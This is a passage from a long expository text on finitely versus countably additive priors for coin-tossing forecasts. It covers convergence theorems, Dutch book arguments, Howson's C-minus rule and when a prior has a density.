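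The hypothesis that exactly one head will occur has probability 1/2 at the start and 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1) after n tails, which is 1024/1025 after ten. When the first head occurs, the probability falls to 0, because that string has positive probability under the fair coin but that date has probability 0 under the lottery. It then stays at 0, however many tails follow. So at the start she gives probability 1/2 to the prospect that the hypothesis is true and that she will come to believe it almost completely, then reject it permanently when the head occurs.

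Yet she also expects to be nearly right at any toss fixed in advance. After ten tosses, her posterior is badly wrong only if the coin is fair and has landed tails every time, which has probability 1/2048. If the lottery determines the date of the head, she is certain that the head comes after the tenth toss, and after any other toss fixed in advance.

The half-adherent prior fails similarly, because the first head reduces the probability of its adherent half to 0 for good.

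In other cases a finitely additive forecaster learns nothing from the data. If the ultrafilter behind the rational prior contains the set of primes, θ has a prime denominator with probability 1. Half of the fractions with prime denominators have even numerators, and those are spread evenly over the interval, so the probability that the numerator is even stays at 1/2 after every possible record.

### Nielsen's two conditions and a counterexample

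Nielsen (2021) asks which finitely additive probabilities converge to the truth, and distinguishes three kinds of convergence. Posteriors converge *in probability* if the probability of a large error at toss n tends to 0 as n grows. They converge *almost surely* if the set of sequences along which they tend to the truth has probability 1. They converge *almost uniformly* if, for any positive ε, there is a set of sequences with probability below ε outside which the errors shrink to 0 at a common rate.

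Under countable additivity, almost-sure and almost-uniform convergence are equivalent, and both imply the first kind. Under finite additivity, almost-uniform convergence still implies the other two, but almost-sure convergence implies neither of the others. For example, suppose a lamp goes out at a time chosen by the infinite lottery. The lamp goes out eventually with probability 1, but at any given time it is still lit with probability 1.

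Nielsen's conditions correspond to the two uses of countable additivity in the proof above:

- *Approximation*: for every event, some finite string event differs from it with as small a probability as one likes.
- *Countable additivity on conditional hitting times*: for every event and every threshold, the probability that the posterior ever exceeds the threshold is the sum of the probabilities that it first does so on toss 1, 2, 3, ….

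He proved that approximation alone is equivalent to convergence in probability. He also cites a theorem of Pomatto and colleagues that makes it equivalent to merging in probability with every forecaster who assigns probability zero to the same events. The numerator example fails the approximation condition. The lone-head forecaster satisfies it but fails the condition on hitting times. Her probability of at least two heads first exceeds 0.6 when the first head appears. She is certain that a head will appear, but her probabilities for the possible dates of the first head sum to only 1/2.

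Nielsen's main theorem was that the two conditions together are equivalent to almost-uniform convergence. In September 2026, Khan and colleagues confirmed that almost-uniform convergence implies both conditions but refuted the converse. In the proof, Nielsen fixes an acceptable error and finds a set of sequences with small probability to remove, but almost-uniform convergence requires one set that works for every error. With countable additivity, one can remove a set of probability at most ε/2 for the first error, ε/4 for the next and so on, and the union of these sets has probability at most ε. With finite additivity alone, infinitely many sets of small probability can have a union of probability 1.

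Their counterexample modifies the lone-head forecaster. The lottery still has part of her probability. Under the rest, the first head comes on toss k with probability 1/2ᵏ. After it, the coin behaves like a fair one with probability ηₖ and otherwise produces only tails. When the first head arrives on toss k, her probability that more will follow is therefore ηₖ. If it is in fact the only head, ηₖ is her error at that moment. The results depend on how these errors behave as k grows:

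| ηₖ | Approximation | Hitting times | Almost-sure convergence | Almost-uniform convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every k (Nielsen's mixture) | yes | no | no | no |
| 1/2 for every k | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1/2 for odd k, 1/3 for other k not divisible by 4, 1/4 for other k not divisible by 8, … | yes | yes | yes | no |
| any values below 1 that tend to 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The third row is a counterexample to the theorem. It requires an ultrafilter in which, for every positive r, the tosses with ηₖ ≤ r form a large set, and every large set contains infinitely many tosses with the same ηₖ. Each error is then harmless on its own, but removing a set of small probability never leaves errors that shrink to zero together.

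The last row shows that even almost-uniform convergence is possible without countable additivity. The second and third rows also have almost-sure convergence, so that property is not unique to countably additive probabilities either.

All four rows follow from the fact, described earlier, that the forecaster's posteriors match those of her countably additive companion for events adjusted only at the sequence of all tails. Lévy's theorem applies to the companion, so the posteriors converge to the truth except on a set of sequences to which the companion gives probability zero. The forecaster may not give that set probability zero. If every ηₖ is below 1, the companion gives each lone-head sequence positive probability, so the exceptional set contains none of them and the lottery gives it probability zero. In Nielsen's mixture, the companion gives each lone-head sequence probability zero, so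 the exceptional set can contain them all.

The forecasters in the last three rows do not treat the tosses as exchangeable, because they consider an early lone head more probable than a late one. But the same remedy works for exchangeable tosses of a coin. Suppose we move half of the uniform part of the half-adherent prior onto the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, giving each positive probability. A head still eliminates the adherent half, but if θ is 1/3, that value keeps some ordinary probability, which further tosses can raise towards 1. The posteriors converge almost surely for every event, although the prior is merely finitely additive.

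Khan and colleagues leave open whether Nielsen's two conditions always imply almost-sure convergence, and which extra condition would repair his theorem. They also found an error in his proof that merely finitely additive probabilities can converge almost uniformly, though the last row establishes this claim in another way. Nielsen sought a merely finitely additive probability that agrees with the fair coin on every event that, if true, some finite record would confirm, such as "a head will appear". No such probability exists, because agreement on those events forces agreement on all events. Every merely finitely additive forecaster must therefore disagree with her countably additive companion about at least one event of this kind.

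### Must a forecaster expect to succeed?

Savage and others used the convergence theorems to defend Bayesian methods against the charge of subjectivity, since people with different priors can expect their opinions to converge as evidence accumulates. Clark Glymour and John Earman objected that the theorems describe only what a Bayesian believes about her future opinions. This objection does not apply to the forecasts of the next toss, because they follow the observed frequency on every sequence.

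Nielsen shows that the posteriors for all events converge along a given sequence only if the probabilities of the observed strings stay above some positive number. Under the uniform prior, these string probabilities shrink to zero on every sequence, so on every sequence the forecaster's posterior for some infinitary event never converges. For example, suppose she sees only tails. Her probability that the first head will come on a toss whose number has an odd number of digits is 10/11 at the start, 1/11 after 9 tails, 10/11 after 99, 1/11 after 999, and so on.

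Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, used the theorems to criticize Bayesianism. He considers hypotheses such as "this sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number", which no finite record can confirm or refute. A forecaster is open-minded about such a hypothesis if, after any record, some further run of data would raise her probability for it above 1/2 and some other run would lower it below 1/2. She never converges to the truth on a sequence that keeps alternating between such runs.

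The forecaster with half of her probability on θ = 1/2 is open-minded about whether the limiting frequency is 1/2. Enough balanced tosses will always raise her probability for it, and enough heads in a row will always lower it. The sequences on which she fails are typical in the topological sense, because they form a *comeager* set. Such a set contains the intersection of countably many open sets, each of which includes an extension of every finite string. Yet countable additivity requires her to give this set probability zero. Belot concludes that the theorems make "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

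Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that topological size is a poor guide to what a modest person should believe. The sequences on which the proportion of heads keeps returning close to both 0 and 1 also form a comeager set. A forecaster who used topological typicality as her standard would therefore have to be certain that the frequency never settles, which is immodest. Nielsen and Stewart answer in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) that Belot can object that countable additivity forbids doubt about convergence without claiming that everyone must have such doubts.

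Elga (2016) pointed out in *Bayesian Humility* that this weaker complaint does not affect someone who requires only finite additivity. Such a Bayesian may have as much doubt as she likes. For example, if the lone-head forecaster gives the lottery 99 percent of her probability instead of half, she is 99 percent sure that she will end up wrong about whether exactly one head comes up. Elga adds that giving up countable additivity does not make Bayesianism more open to the charge of subjectivity.

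*Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the supposedly modest opinions offered by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart are deceptive. The lone-head forecaster shows why this criticism is serious. A modest person might expect to remain unsure, but this forecaster expects the evidence to make her certain of a falsehood, and she can already describe that evidence. Elga's reply still defeats the claim that Bayesians as such must be certain of success, but it does not supply an attractive example of doubt.

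Huttegger looks for modesty without giving up the usual rules of probability. He replaces the infinite sequence with one of ν tosses, where ν is a *nonstandard* whole number, larger than every ordinary one. Probabilities may be infinitesimal, and they add up over the ν tosses as they would over a finite number. Posteriors for a hypothesis then converge to the truth, except with infinitesimal probability, exactly when tosses at infinitely late stages add nothing significant to what the forecaster already knows. For a fair coin, convergence fails for the hypothesis "the last toss is heads", because its probability stays at 1/2 until the last toss. Huttegger also proves that posteriors make only a finite number of noticeable swings, again except with infinitesimal probability.

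A forecaster can then expect to learn the hypotheses that finite data can approximate and doubt that she will learn the others, without expecting her opinions to fluctuate forever. But this requires a different account of what an endless sequence is. In an ordinary infinite sequence, every toss comes after finitely many others, and Lévy's theorem still implies that a countably additive forecaster must be certain she will learn the other hypotheses too.

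## Arguments over whether countable additivity is required

The convergence theorems give a forecaster a motive for adopting countable additivity. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, calls them the most important reason to want it. But Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, thinks citing them as evidence for countable additivity begs the question, because they establish convergence with probability 1 under a probability that is itself assumed to be countably additive. To show that countable additivity is required, one has to find a mistake in the opinions of someone whose probabilities are not countably additive.

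### Equal treatment of infinitely many cases

De Finetti saw no mistake in spreading probability evenly over an infinite list. A forecaster may spread hers evenly over finitely many possibilities or over an interval, as the uniform prior does, and he saw no reason why such a list should be different. He also thought a rule of consistency may rule out combinations of opinions that defeat themselves but should stay neutral about the facts. Countable additivity is not neutral, because it requires anyone who faces an infinite list to put nearly all her probability on finitely many items, whatever she knows about them.

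Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, asks why rational decisions should have to respect symmetry or open-mindedness. When people choose a number, they never treat all numbers equally. Someone could easily pick 1729, but hardly anyone could have picked 2⁷⁷²³²⁹¹⁷ − 1 before its discovery in 2017. That number, the largest known prime when Liu was writing, would fill about 6,685 pages of A4. Savage sided with de Finetti on countable additivity, but agreed that a postulate requiring equally probable partitions would be "flagrantly ad hoc".

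These objections show that nobody has to treat all the integers alike, but de Finetti claimed only that one may. Howson denies that one may, because in the infinite lottery, whichever number you name, the winning number is certain to be larger. He compares defending this to the old "proof" that every positive integer is small, since 1 is small and adding 1 to a small number gives another small number. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, argues that countable additivity may be given up for this lottery without seriously threatening its use in most applications.

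The fairness argument is weaker for a coin than it seems. A forecaster can treat the possible values of θ evenly by using the uniform prior, which is countably additive. She needs a merely finitely additive prior, which de Finetti allows, only if she is convinced that θ belongs to some countably infinite set, such as the rational numbers, and wants to give each member the same probability.

Savage also chose not to require countable additivity because he wanted every set of possibilities to have a probability. Finitely additive probabilities can extend length to every subset of the interval from 0 to 1, but he cited a theorem of Stanisław Ulam to show that countably additive ones cannot. Liu answers that Ulam's result depends on the continuum hypothesis, and that Robert Solovay described a model of set theory in 1970 in which every set of real numbers has a length. The full axiom of choice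 fails in Solovay's model, but anyone who wanted to avoid the non-constructive proofs behind the infinite lottery would give it up too. A simpler answer is to assign probabilities only to the events that finite strings generate, which include every event about the tosses that a statistician is likely to need.

### Finitely many bets

De Finetti's test of consistency uses bets. A forecaster's probability for an event is the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of such trades that loses her money whatever happens.

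Suppose a bettor prices three tickets, each paying 1 if its outcome occurs, at 0.30 for "heads, heads", 0.30 for "heads, tails" and 0.50 for "heads on the first toss". A bookmaker sells her the first two tickets for a total of 0.60 and buys the third from her for 0.50. If the first toss is heads, she collects 1 and pays out 1. If it is tails, no ticket pays. She loses 0.10 either way.

De Finetti called a set of prices *coherent* if no finite collection of bets guarantees a loss of at least some fixed amount. He proved that coherent prices satisfy the axioms listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*: no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and probabilities of incompatible events add. These axioms require finite additivity but not countable additivity. He later preferred a test without a bookmaker, in which the forecaster receives a penalty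 equal to the squared difference between her probability and 1 if the event happens, or 0 if it doesn't. Her probabilities pass the test if no other set would have reduced the penalty in every case. According to Howson, arguments of this type also seem to need additional assumptions to establish countable additivity.

### Infinitely many bets

With infinitely many bets, the half-adherent forecaster can be made to lose. Her probabilities for the date of the first head, 1/(2n(n + 1)) for toss n, sum to only 1/2, although she is certain that a head will come. Now a bookmaker offers her the following:

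- For each n, she receives 1/(2n(n + 1)) and promises to pay 0.90 if the first head comes on toss n.
- She receives 0.10 and promises to pay 0.90 if no head ever comes.

By her own probabilities, each of these deals makes a profit on average. Together they bring in 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, but she will owe 0.90 on exactly one of them, so she loses 0.30 whatever the coin does.

Ernest Adams published a set of bets of this kind in 1962, and Liu works through it for a number chosen partly by the infinite lottery. In 1999, Jon Williamson turned the idea into a general argument for countable additivity. Its three premises are that a forecaster should accept each bet her probabilities favour, that if she should accept each of them she should accept them all together, and that it is irrational to accept a collection of bets sure to lose.

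De Finetti rejected the premise that someone willing to accept each bet separately must accept them all together. He called it the hypothesis of "rigidity with respect to risk" and thought it false, strictly speaking, even for two bets, because a cautious person may want either of two gambles but not both. It is accurate enough for a few bets with small stakes, and the arguments for the finitely additive axioms and the multiplication rule need at most three bets. He said that extending it to infinitely many bets begs the question.

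The half-adherent forecaster, for example, expects a profit after any finite number of these deals, but she would refuse the whole collection if the bookmaker offered it as one contract, 0.60 now for 0.90 later. She can consistently accept each deal and refuse the collection unless the value of a contract must equal the sum of the values of its infinitely many parts, which is countable additivity applied to money.

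A more common objection is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. Liu replies that Bayesian theory already assumes agents who see every logical consequence of their beliefs, so it would be a double standard to appeal to human limits only when it comes to betting. This answers the practical objection but not de Finetti's, since an agent with unlimited powers could still value the whole contract differently from the sum of its parts.

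### Losing with countable additivity

Vann McGee attacked the argument from another side in 1999, by constructing a sure loss for someone with perfectly ordinary opinions. She thinks a coin is fair, and her probabilities are countably additive. The bets depend on when the first tail comes:

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first toss is heads | 3 if the first tail is on toss 1 | 1 |
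| 2 | 4 if the first tail is on toss 1 | 12 if it is on toss 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 if the first tail is on toss 2 | 32 if it is on toss 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 if the first tail is on toss 3 | 80 if it is on toss 4 | 1 |

The series continues in the same way, and each bet cancels the win on the one before it. If the first tail comes on toss 1, she wins 3 and loses 4. If it comes later, she loses 1 on the first bet, and her later win and loss are equal. If every toss is heads, she loses 1 on the first bet and the others are called off. So she has a net loss of 1 in every case. Richard Pettigrew concluded in 2020 that losing on infinitely many bets is not a sign of irrationality.

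In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* (2026), Lopez-Wild argues that Pettigrew gave up too quickly. The expected gain after n of McGee's bets is n, but the whole series is worth −1, so the expected values of the finite parts do not approach the expected value of the total. Lopez-Wild proposes to count only *mean-convergent* collections of bets, where the expected values of the finite parts do approach that of the total. The proposal builds on a theorem in David Freedman's lecture notes. If bookmakers may combine infinitely many bets as long as the running total stays within a fixed bound, they can guarantee a loss for a forecaster exactly when her probabilities are not countably additive.

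The two restrictions are not equivalent for a forecaster who is only finitely additive, and the argument has to work against such a forecaster. The half-adherent forecaster calculates that the running expected value of the deals above climbs towards 0.15, while the total is worth −0.30. Her collection, like McGee's, is therefore not mean-convergent. Freedman's bound does separate the two collections, because her running total stays between −0.90 and 0.60, while McGee's stakes grow without limit. Lopez-Wild can reasonably say that no real bookmaker has unlimited money. But a limit on the stakes gives the forecaster no reason to accept infinitely many small bets as a package, and de Finetti rejected the premise that she should.

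### Why stop at countable?

Another problem with Williamson's argument is that it would rule out every prior with a density, along with the merely finitely additive ones. A forecaster with the uniform prior gives every exact value of θ probability 0, so 0 is her fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if θ has that value. If she sells one such ticket for each value, she collects nothing and is certain to owe 1.

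Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?* (2013), repairs this with an idea from Brian Skyrms. The forecaster need only accept bets at prices strictly better than fair, so she gets a small premium on each. Against the rational prior, a bookmaker can list the rational numbers and pay her 0.05 for a ticket on the first, 0.025 for the second, 0.0125 for the third and so on. He pays another 0.10 for a ticket on θ being irrational. She collects 0.20 in total and owes 1 whatever θ is. The same strategy fails against the uniform prior, because uncountably many positive premiums always have an infinite sum. This gives defenders of countable additivity a principled reason not to require additivity over uncountable collections as well, although the book against the rational prior still relies on her accepting infinitely many bets together.

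Easwaran's other argument does not involve bets. It uses a *Comparative Principle*, adapted from Alexander Pruss: if two lotteries have the same tickets and exactly one winner each, the tickets cannot all be more likely to win in one lottery than in the other. Compare the infinite lottery with one in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the number of tosses is the winning ticket. Ticket n has probability 0 in the infinite lottery and 1/2ⁿ in the coin lottery, so every ticket is more likely to win in the coin lottery, which violates the principle.

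The same comparison can be made whenever countable additivity fails. If the probabilities over a countable partition sum to 1 − ε, adding ε/2 to the first cell's probability, ε/4 to the second's and so on makes every cell more probable. This is impossible with an uncountable partition, because every cell would then have positive probability. For some n, more than n cells would have a probability above 1/n, and their total would exceed 1.

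A defender of finite additivity can reply that the principle restates countable additivity. It holds for finite lotteries because the probabilities add up to 1, so one ticket's gain is another's loss, but she denies that they must add up to 1 over an infinite list of tickets. Still, this version is more awkward for her than the betting version, because she can decline a package of infinitely many bets, but here she must say that every ticket-holder would benefit from changing lotteries.

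### One trade and no constant prize

In *A Conflict Between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (1983), Seidenfeld and Schervish argue that three claims cannot all be true: that preferences among bets determine the standard of coherence, that merely finitely additive probabilities are coherent, and that there may be no prize whose value is the same whatever happens.

Whether a trade counts as a Dutch book can depend on the unit in which losses are measured. Suppose a voucher can be exchanged for 1/n dollars if ticket n wins the infinite lottery. The voucher is always worth something, but for any positive amount, the forecaster gives probability 1 to its being worth less. Its expected value is therefore 0, and she is indifferent between keeping it and giving it away. If she gives it away, she loses 1/n dollars whichever ticket wins. No positive amount is a lower bound for that loss,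 so the trade does not violate de Finetti's definition of coherence. Measured in vouchers, however, she loses exactly one in every case, so the same trade is a Dutch book.

Whether she is coherent thus depends on treating dollars, rather than vouchers, as the prize of constant value. If nothing has constant value, the test is inconclusive. If the coin lottery replaced the infinite one, the voucher would be worth 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/24 + …, or about 0.69 dollars, and nobody would give it away. *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) lists this indifference towards a strictly better option and money pumps as the two known kinds of dominance paradox that follow from failures of countable additivity.

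Defenders of de Finetti's position can insist that bets be made in dollars, or accept that a sure loss need not matter when it is almost certain to be smaller than any given positive amount. Neither answer is absurd, but they can no longer attribute the problem to combining infinitely many bets.

### Continuity as an axiom of preference

Savage derived probabilities from preferences. On this approach, a forecaster considers one event more probable than another if she would rather have a prize depend on it. Neth derives probabilities from weaker axioms than Savage's, which allow many irrational preferences, and again the result is only finite additivity. Getting further takes an axiom of another kind, which Villegas supplied in 1964. His *monotone continuity* concerns a growing sequence of events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, each including the one before, whose union is A:

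if no Aₙ is more probable than B, then A is not more probable than B.

A matching condition applies to decreasing sequences of events. Villegas proved that if every event of positive probability can be split further, this axiom gives a unique probability, which is countably additive. Liu restates the axiom in terms of preferences between prizes, as an eighth postulate for Savage's system.

The half-adherent forecaster violates it. Let Aₙ be the event that a head comes within n tosses, A the event that a head eventually comes, and B the event that a separate fair coin lands heads. She gives every Aₙ a probability below 1/2, so she would rather bet on B than on any Aₙ. But she is certain of A, so she would rather bet on A than on B.

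It is hard to call the axiom an independent reason for countable additivity because, given the rest of the theory, it holds exactly when the probabilities are countably additive. Someone who accepts the half-adherent prior also accepts this pattern of preferences. The axiom does have one advantage over the Dutch book, because it compares only two tickets at a time and doesn't require anyone to hold infinitely many. Liu adds that Savage's system already allows countable unions of events, which is odd if probabilities are only finitely additive. Savage admitted that this might seem peculiar.

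### Howson's change of mind

Colin Howson changed his position on whether countable additivity is required between 2008 and 2019. In *De Finetti, Countable Additivity, Consistency and Coherence* (2008), he defended de Finetti's view of what a genuine consistency rule may demand, and compared such rules to those of deductive logic. In 2014 he still rejected the requirement, but he was troubled by Dubins's example, in which a forecaster assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that a number was chosen by the infinite lottery, and knows that learning the number will reduce this probability to 0, whatever the number is.

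De Finetti had called such surprises paradoxical "only until we become accustomed to them". In 2014 Howson instead used the example to argue against conditioning. He combined it with Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, which requires a forecaster to adopt now any probability that she knows she will reach by a sound method. If conditioning on the announced number is sound, she should already give the lottery probability 0. But she has no evidence against the lottery, so it would be absurd to forbid her a probability of 1/2. Howson concluded that conditioning is not sound here, and so cannot be a general rule for someone who accepts only finite additivity.

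A betting strategy of de Finetti's lends this some support. In the coin version, the half-adherent forecaster has to guess after the first head whether θ belongs to the adherent half of her prior. If she conditions, she always guesses that it does not, and her prior probability that this guess is right is 1/2. She could instead guess that it does if the first head comes after toss 99, and that it does not otherwise. She is then certain to be right if θ belongs to the adherent half, and right with probability 0.99 if it belongs to the uniform half. Her overall probability of being right is 0.995, and a later cutoff would raise it further.

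In *Beyond finite additivity*, submitted in 2019 and published after his death, Howson calls his earlier solution a "strategy of despair", since conditioning is how Bayesians learn from experience. He instead blames the infinite lottery and argues against it from deductive logic. In ordinary first-order logic, whatever follows from infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them. Finite additivity then guarantees that someone certain of the premises is certain of the conclusion. This guarantee fails for infinitary statements. Someone with the infinite lottery's probabilities is certain of each ticket that it will lose, but also certain that some ticket will win.

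To restore the guarantee, he adds the *C-minus* rule, under which a conjunction of countably many statements has probability 1 if each statement does. In Dubins's example, "if the number is n, the lottery did not choose it" has probability 1 for every n. Together these statements imply that the lottery did not choose the number, so the probability that it did must have been 0 from the start. C-minus also rules out the infinite lottery itself, along with the half-adherent and rational priors.

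A version of the rule for uncountably many statements would also exclude the uniform prior, which makes "θ is not x" certain for every x. Howson answers that we can only measure a quantity to within an interval, and that an interval can be divided into at most countably many smaller ones. This answer seems to undercut his own rule, at least for coins, because nobody can measure θ precisely enough to tell whether it is rational.

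C-minus is also much weaker than countable additivity, and it permits close relatives of the paradox. In one example, a number is chosen by one of two methods, each with prior probability 1/2. The first method gives each number n probability 1/2ⁿ. The second gives each n half as much, and the remaining half of its probability is not attached to any particular number. Whichever number comes up, the second method then has probability 1/3, so the forecaster knows in advance that her probability for it will fall from 1/2 to 1/3. C-minus permits this because every combination of method and number has positive probability, so the only statements about the method and the number that have probability 1 are logical certainties.

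The coin example is similar. The previous section repaired the half-adherent prior by giving each of the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … some ordinary probability. A set of values of θ then has probability zero only if it has length zero and contains none of these fractions, and the union of countably many such sets also has probability zero. The repaired prior therefore satisfies C-minus. But its probabilities for the date of the first head still sum to 1/2, and it still makes an eventual head certain, so the forecaster would lose 0.30 to the same kind of book as before. Howson was confident about C-minus but left open whether to adopt countable additivity as well.

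### What this means for coin tosses

Whether a set of bets is a Dutch book depends only on the prices and payoffs. A finitely additive exchangeable forecaster and her countably additive counterpart put the same price on every finite string, so any collection of bets on finite strings, even an infinite one, that guarantees a loss for one guarantees a loss for the other. McGee's bets are of this kind, and both forecasters would lose. If the total price of the tickets is finite, as Williamson requires, bets on finite strings cannot guarantee a loss for either forecaster, because the counterpart's expected gains add up to exactly zero. The half-adherent forecaster lost 0.30 only because the bookmaker included a ticket on "no head ever comes", which she prices at 0 and her counterpart prices at 1/2.

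The Comparative Principle and monotone continuity also need infinitary events. By the compactness argument given earlier, any partition of the sequences into finite string events has finitely many cells, and if the union of a growing sequence of finite string events is itself a finite string event, the sequence reaches that union after finitely many steps. De Finetti's fairness argument makes just as little difference to forecasts, since someone who treats all rational values of θ alike, as he allows, ends up following Laplace's rule.

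The situation is different when each observation can be any positive integer, because a single draw then settles every bet in the Dutch book against the infinite lottery, including the bet that the next number is 7. A forecaster who thinks the draws come from such a lottery gives probability 0 to the next number being at most a million. Any countably additive forecaster can name a finite limit that she is 99 percent sure the next number will not exceed. The two forecasters therefore disagree about the next observation, and one draw could count against either of them.

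## What it means for a prior to have a density

Whether a prior has a density depends on a *reference measure*, a fixed countably additive measure that assigns sizes to sets of values of θ. The usual choice is length on the interval from 0 to 1, extended to sets that are not intervals. A set has length zero if intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover it. Every countable set, such as the rational numbers, has length zero.

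A prior has a density exactly when it is countably additive and assigns probability zero to every set of length zero. Neither condition alone restricts forecasts of coin tosses, but the two together do.

### Three conditions

Write λ(A) for the length of a set A and ν(A) for its prior probability. The prior might satisfy any of these conditions:

- The *null-set condition*: if λ(A) = 0, then ν(A) = 0.
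- The *small-set condition*: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every set A with λ(A) < δ has ν(A) < ε.
- The *density condition*: there is a function f, never negative, such that ν(A) = ∫ f dλ over A, for every set A.

Textbooks call either of the first two conditions "absolute continuity", since they are equivalent for countably additive measures. Schönherr and Schuricht (2017) need to distinguish them in *Pure Measures, Density Measures and the Dual of L^∞*, so they use the name only for the small-set condition and call the null-set condition "weak" absolute continuity.

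The density 1/(2√θ) grows without limit near 0. The probability that θ is at most x is √x, and no set of length x has a higher probability, because the density decreases as θ increases. The small-set condition therefore holds with δ = ε². For example, any set of length below 0.0001 has probability below 0.01.

Every prior ν with a density satisfies the small-set condition. For any ε > 0, there is a height M large enough that the area under the density curve and above M is less than ε/2. Then ν(A) is at most M λ(A) + ε/2, so ν(A) < ε whenever λ(A) < δ = ε/(2M). The small-set condition implies the null-set condition, because a set of length zero is smaller than every δ, so its probability is below every ε and must be zero.

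The null-set condition implies the small-set condition if the prior is countably additive. *Measures and all that* (2014) proves this by contradiction. If the small-set condition fails for some ε, then for each n there is a set Aₙ with length below 1/2ⁿ and probability at least ε. Let Bₙ be the union of Aₙ and all the later sets Aₙ₊₁, Aₙ₊₂, …, which has length below 2/2ⁿ. The sets Bₙ shrink to a set of length zero. Each Bₙ has probability at least ε, so by countable additivity their limit does too, which contradicts the null-set condition.

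The Radon–Nikodym theorem states that a countably additive prior that satisfies the null-set condition has a density. *Lecture notes* (2026) proves this by considering all functions whose integral over each set A is at most ν(A), and picking one with the largest total integral. If some probability were still left over, there would be a set of positive length such that, on every part of it, the leftover probability is at least some fixed positive multiple η of the length. Raising the function by η on that set would give a larger total, contradicting the choice of function. To find the set, the proof takes sets on which the leftover probability minus η times the length gets ever closer to its maximum, and combines them into one that attains the maximum, which countable additivity makes possible.

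### Probability that piles up next to 0

The theorem fails without countable additivity. One counterexample, called the *shrinking-interval prior* here, is built from the uniform distributions on the intervals from 0 to 1/N. It gives each set of values of θ the generalised limit of the set's probabilities under these distributions as N grows. Schönherr and Schuricht construct essentially this measure in any number of dimensions.

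A set of length zero has probability zero at every stage, so it has probability zero in the limit, and the null-set condition holds. But the interval from 0 to δ has probability 1 for every positive δ, so the small-set condition fails. No density exists, because the area under a density between 0 and δ must approach zero as δ does.

Schönherr and Schuricht complain that most earlier examples of purely finitely additive measures were defined on the integers or had values nobody could compute even on simple sets. This measure is easier to handle. For example, the union of the lower halves of the intervals between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n has probability 1/2 whatever the ultrafilter, because the proportion of the interval from 0 to δ that it fills tends to 1/2 as δ shrinks to 0.

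Both stronger conditions imply countable additivity. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be disjoint sets with union A, and let Rₙ be what is left of A after removing the first n sets.

- Under the small-set condition, λ(Rₙ) tends to 0 because length is countably additive, so ν(Rₙ) tends to 0 as well. Since ν(A) = ν(A₁) + … + ν(Aₙ) + ν(Rₙ), the probabilities of the pieces add up to ν(A).
- Under the density condition, the integral of f over A is the sum of its integrals over A₁, A₂, A₃, …, because λ is countably additive. These integrals are ν(A) and the probabilities of the pieces.

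The second argument works for any countably additive reference measure, not just length, so a merely finitely additive prior has no density with respect to any such measure.

Toland (2018), in *Localizing Weak Convergence in L_∞*, combines the Yosida–Hewitt decomposition with the Radon–Nikodym theorem to show that every prior satisfying the null-set condition is the sum of a part with a density and a purely finitely additive part. If the purely finitely additive part is not zero, there are shrinking sets, with lengths tending to zero, that each contain all its mass. For the shrinking-interval prior, these sets are the intervals from 0 to 1/N.

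On its own, the null-set condition has no effect on forecasts. Any countably additive prior, even one that puts all its probability on θ = 1/2, can be blurred by replacing θ at stage N with (1 − 1/N)θ + U/N, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of θ. The blurred prior has a density. The generalised limit of the blurred priors gives every set of length zero probability zero. Because the blur disappears as N grows, this limit also gives every continuous function the same average as the original prior, so the forecasts are the same. A forecaster can satisfy either countable additivity or the null-set condition without changing any forecast, but often cannot satisfy both.

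### Which priors pass

| Prior | Null-set condition | Countably additive | Has a density | Its counterpart has a density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All on θ = 1/2 | no | yes | no | no |
| Cantor prior | no | yes | no | no |
| Half-adherent prior | no | no | no | no |
| Shrinking-interval prior | yes | no | no | no |
| Rational prior | no | no | no | yes |
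| Rational prior with fractions widened to tiny intervals | yes | no | no | yes |

The half-adherent prior fails the null-set condition because it puts half of its probability on the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If that half were spread by the shrinking-interval method instead, the prior would satisfy the condition and every forecast would stay the same, but the prior would still have no density.

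The last row is the variant of the rational prior used earlier to illustrate Hensgen's example. Its countably additive counterpart is the uniform prior. Toland notes that such examples contradict a claim in Yosida and Hewitt's original paper, which implied that the countably additive counterpart of a purely finitely additive measure must concentrate on a set of length zero.

The *Cantor prior* shows that a countably additive prior can lack a density without giving any single value positive probability. Its construction starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly removes the middle third of every remaining piece. After m steps, 2ᵐ pieces remain, and the prior gives each one probability 1/2ᵐ. Each piece has length 1/3ᵐ, so their total length is (2/3)ᵐ, which is about 0.0003 after 20 steps, but their total probability is always 1. In the limit, all the probability is on a set of length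 zero, with none on any single point. The prior still gives unremarkable forecasts, with the probability of heads rising from 1/2 on the first toss to 3/4 after one head, compared with 2/3 under Laplace's rule.

These countably additive priors can have a density relative to a different reference measure. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 1/2 to θ = 1/2 and spreads the rest uniformly. Her prior has no density relative to length, but it has the constant density 1/2 relative to length plus a unit of mass at 1/2. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) treats mixtures of this kind in the same way. Every countably additive prior has a density relative to itself, equal to 1 everywhere. Requiring a density therefore rules out none of these priors until the reference measure is specified, and choosing length rules out any prior that gives positive probability to an exact value of θ.

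### Positive density

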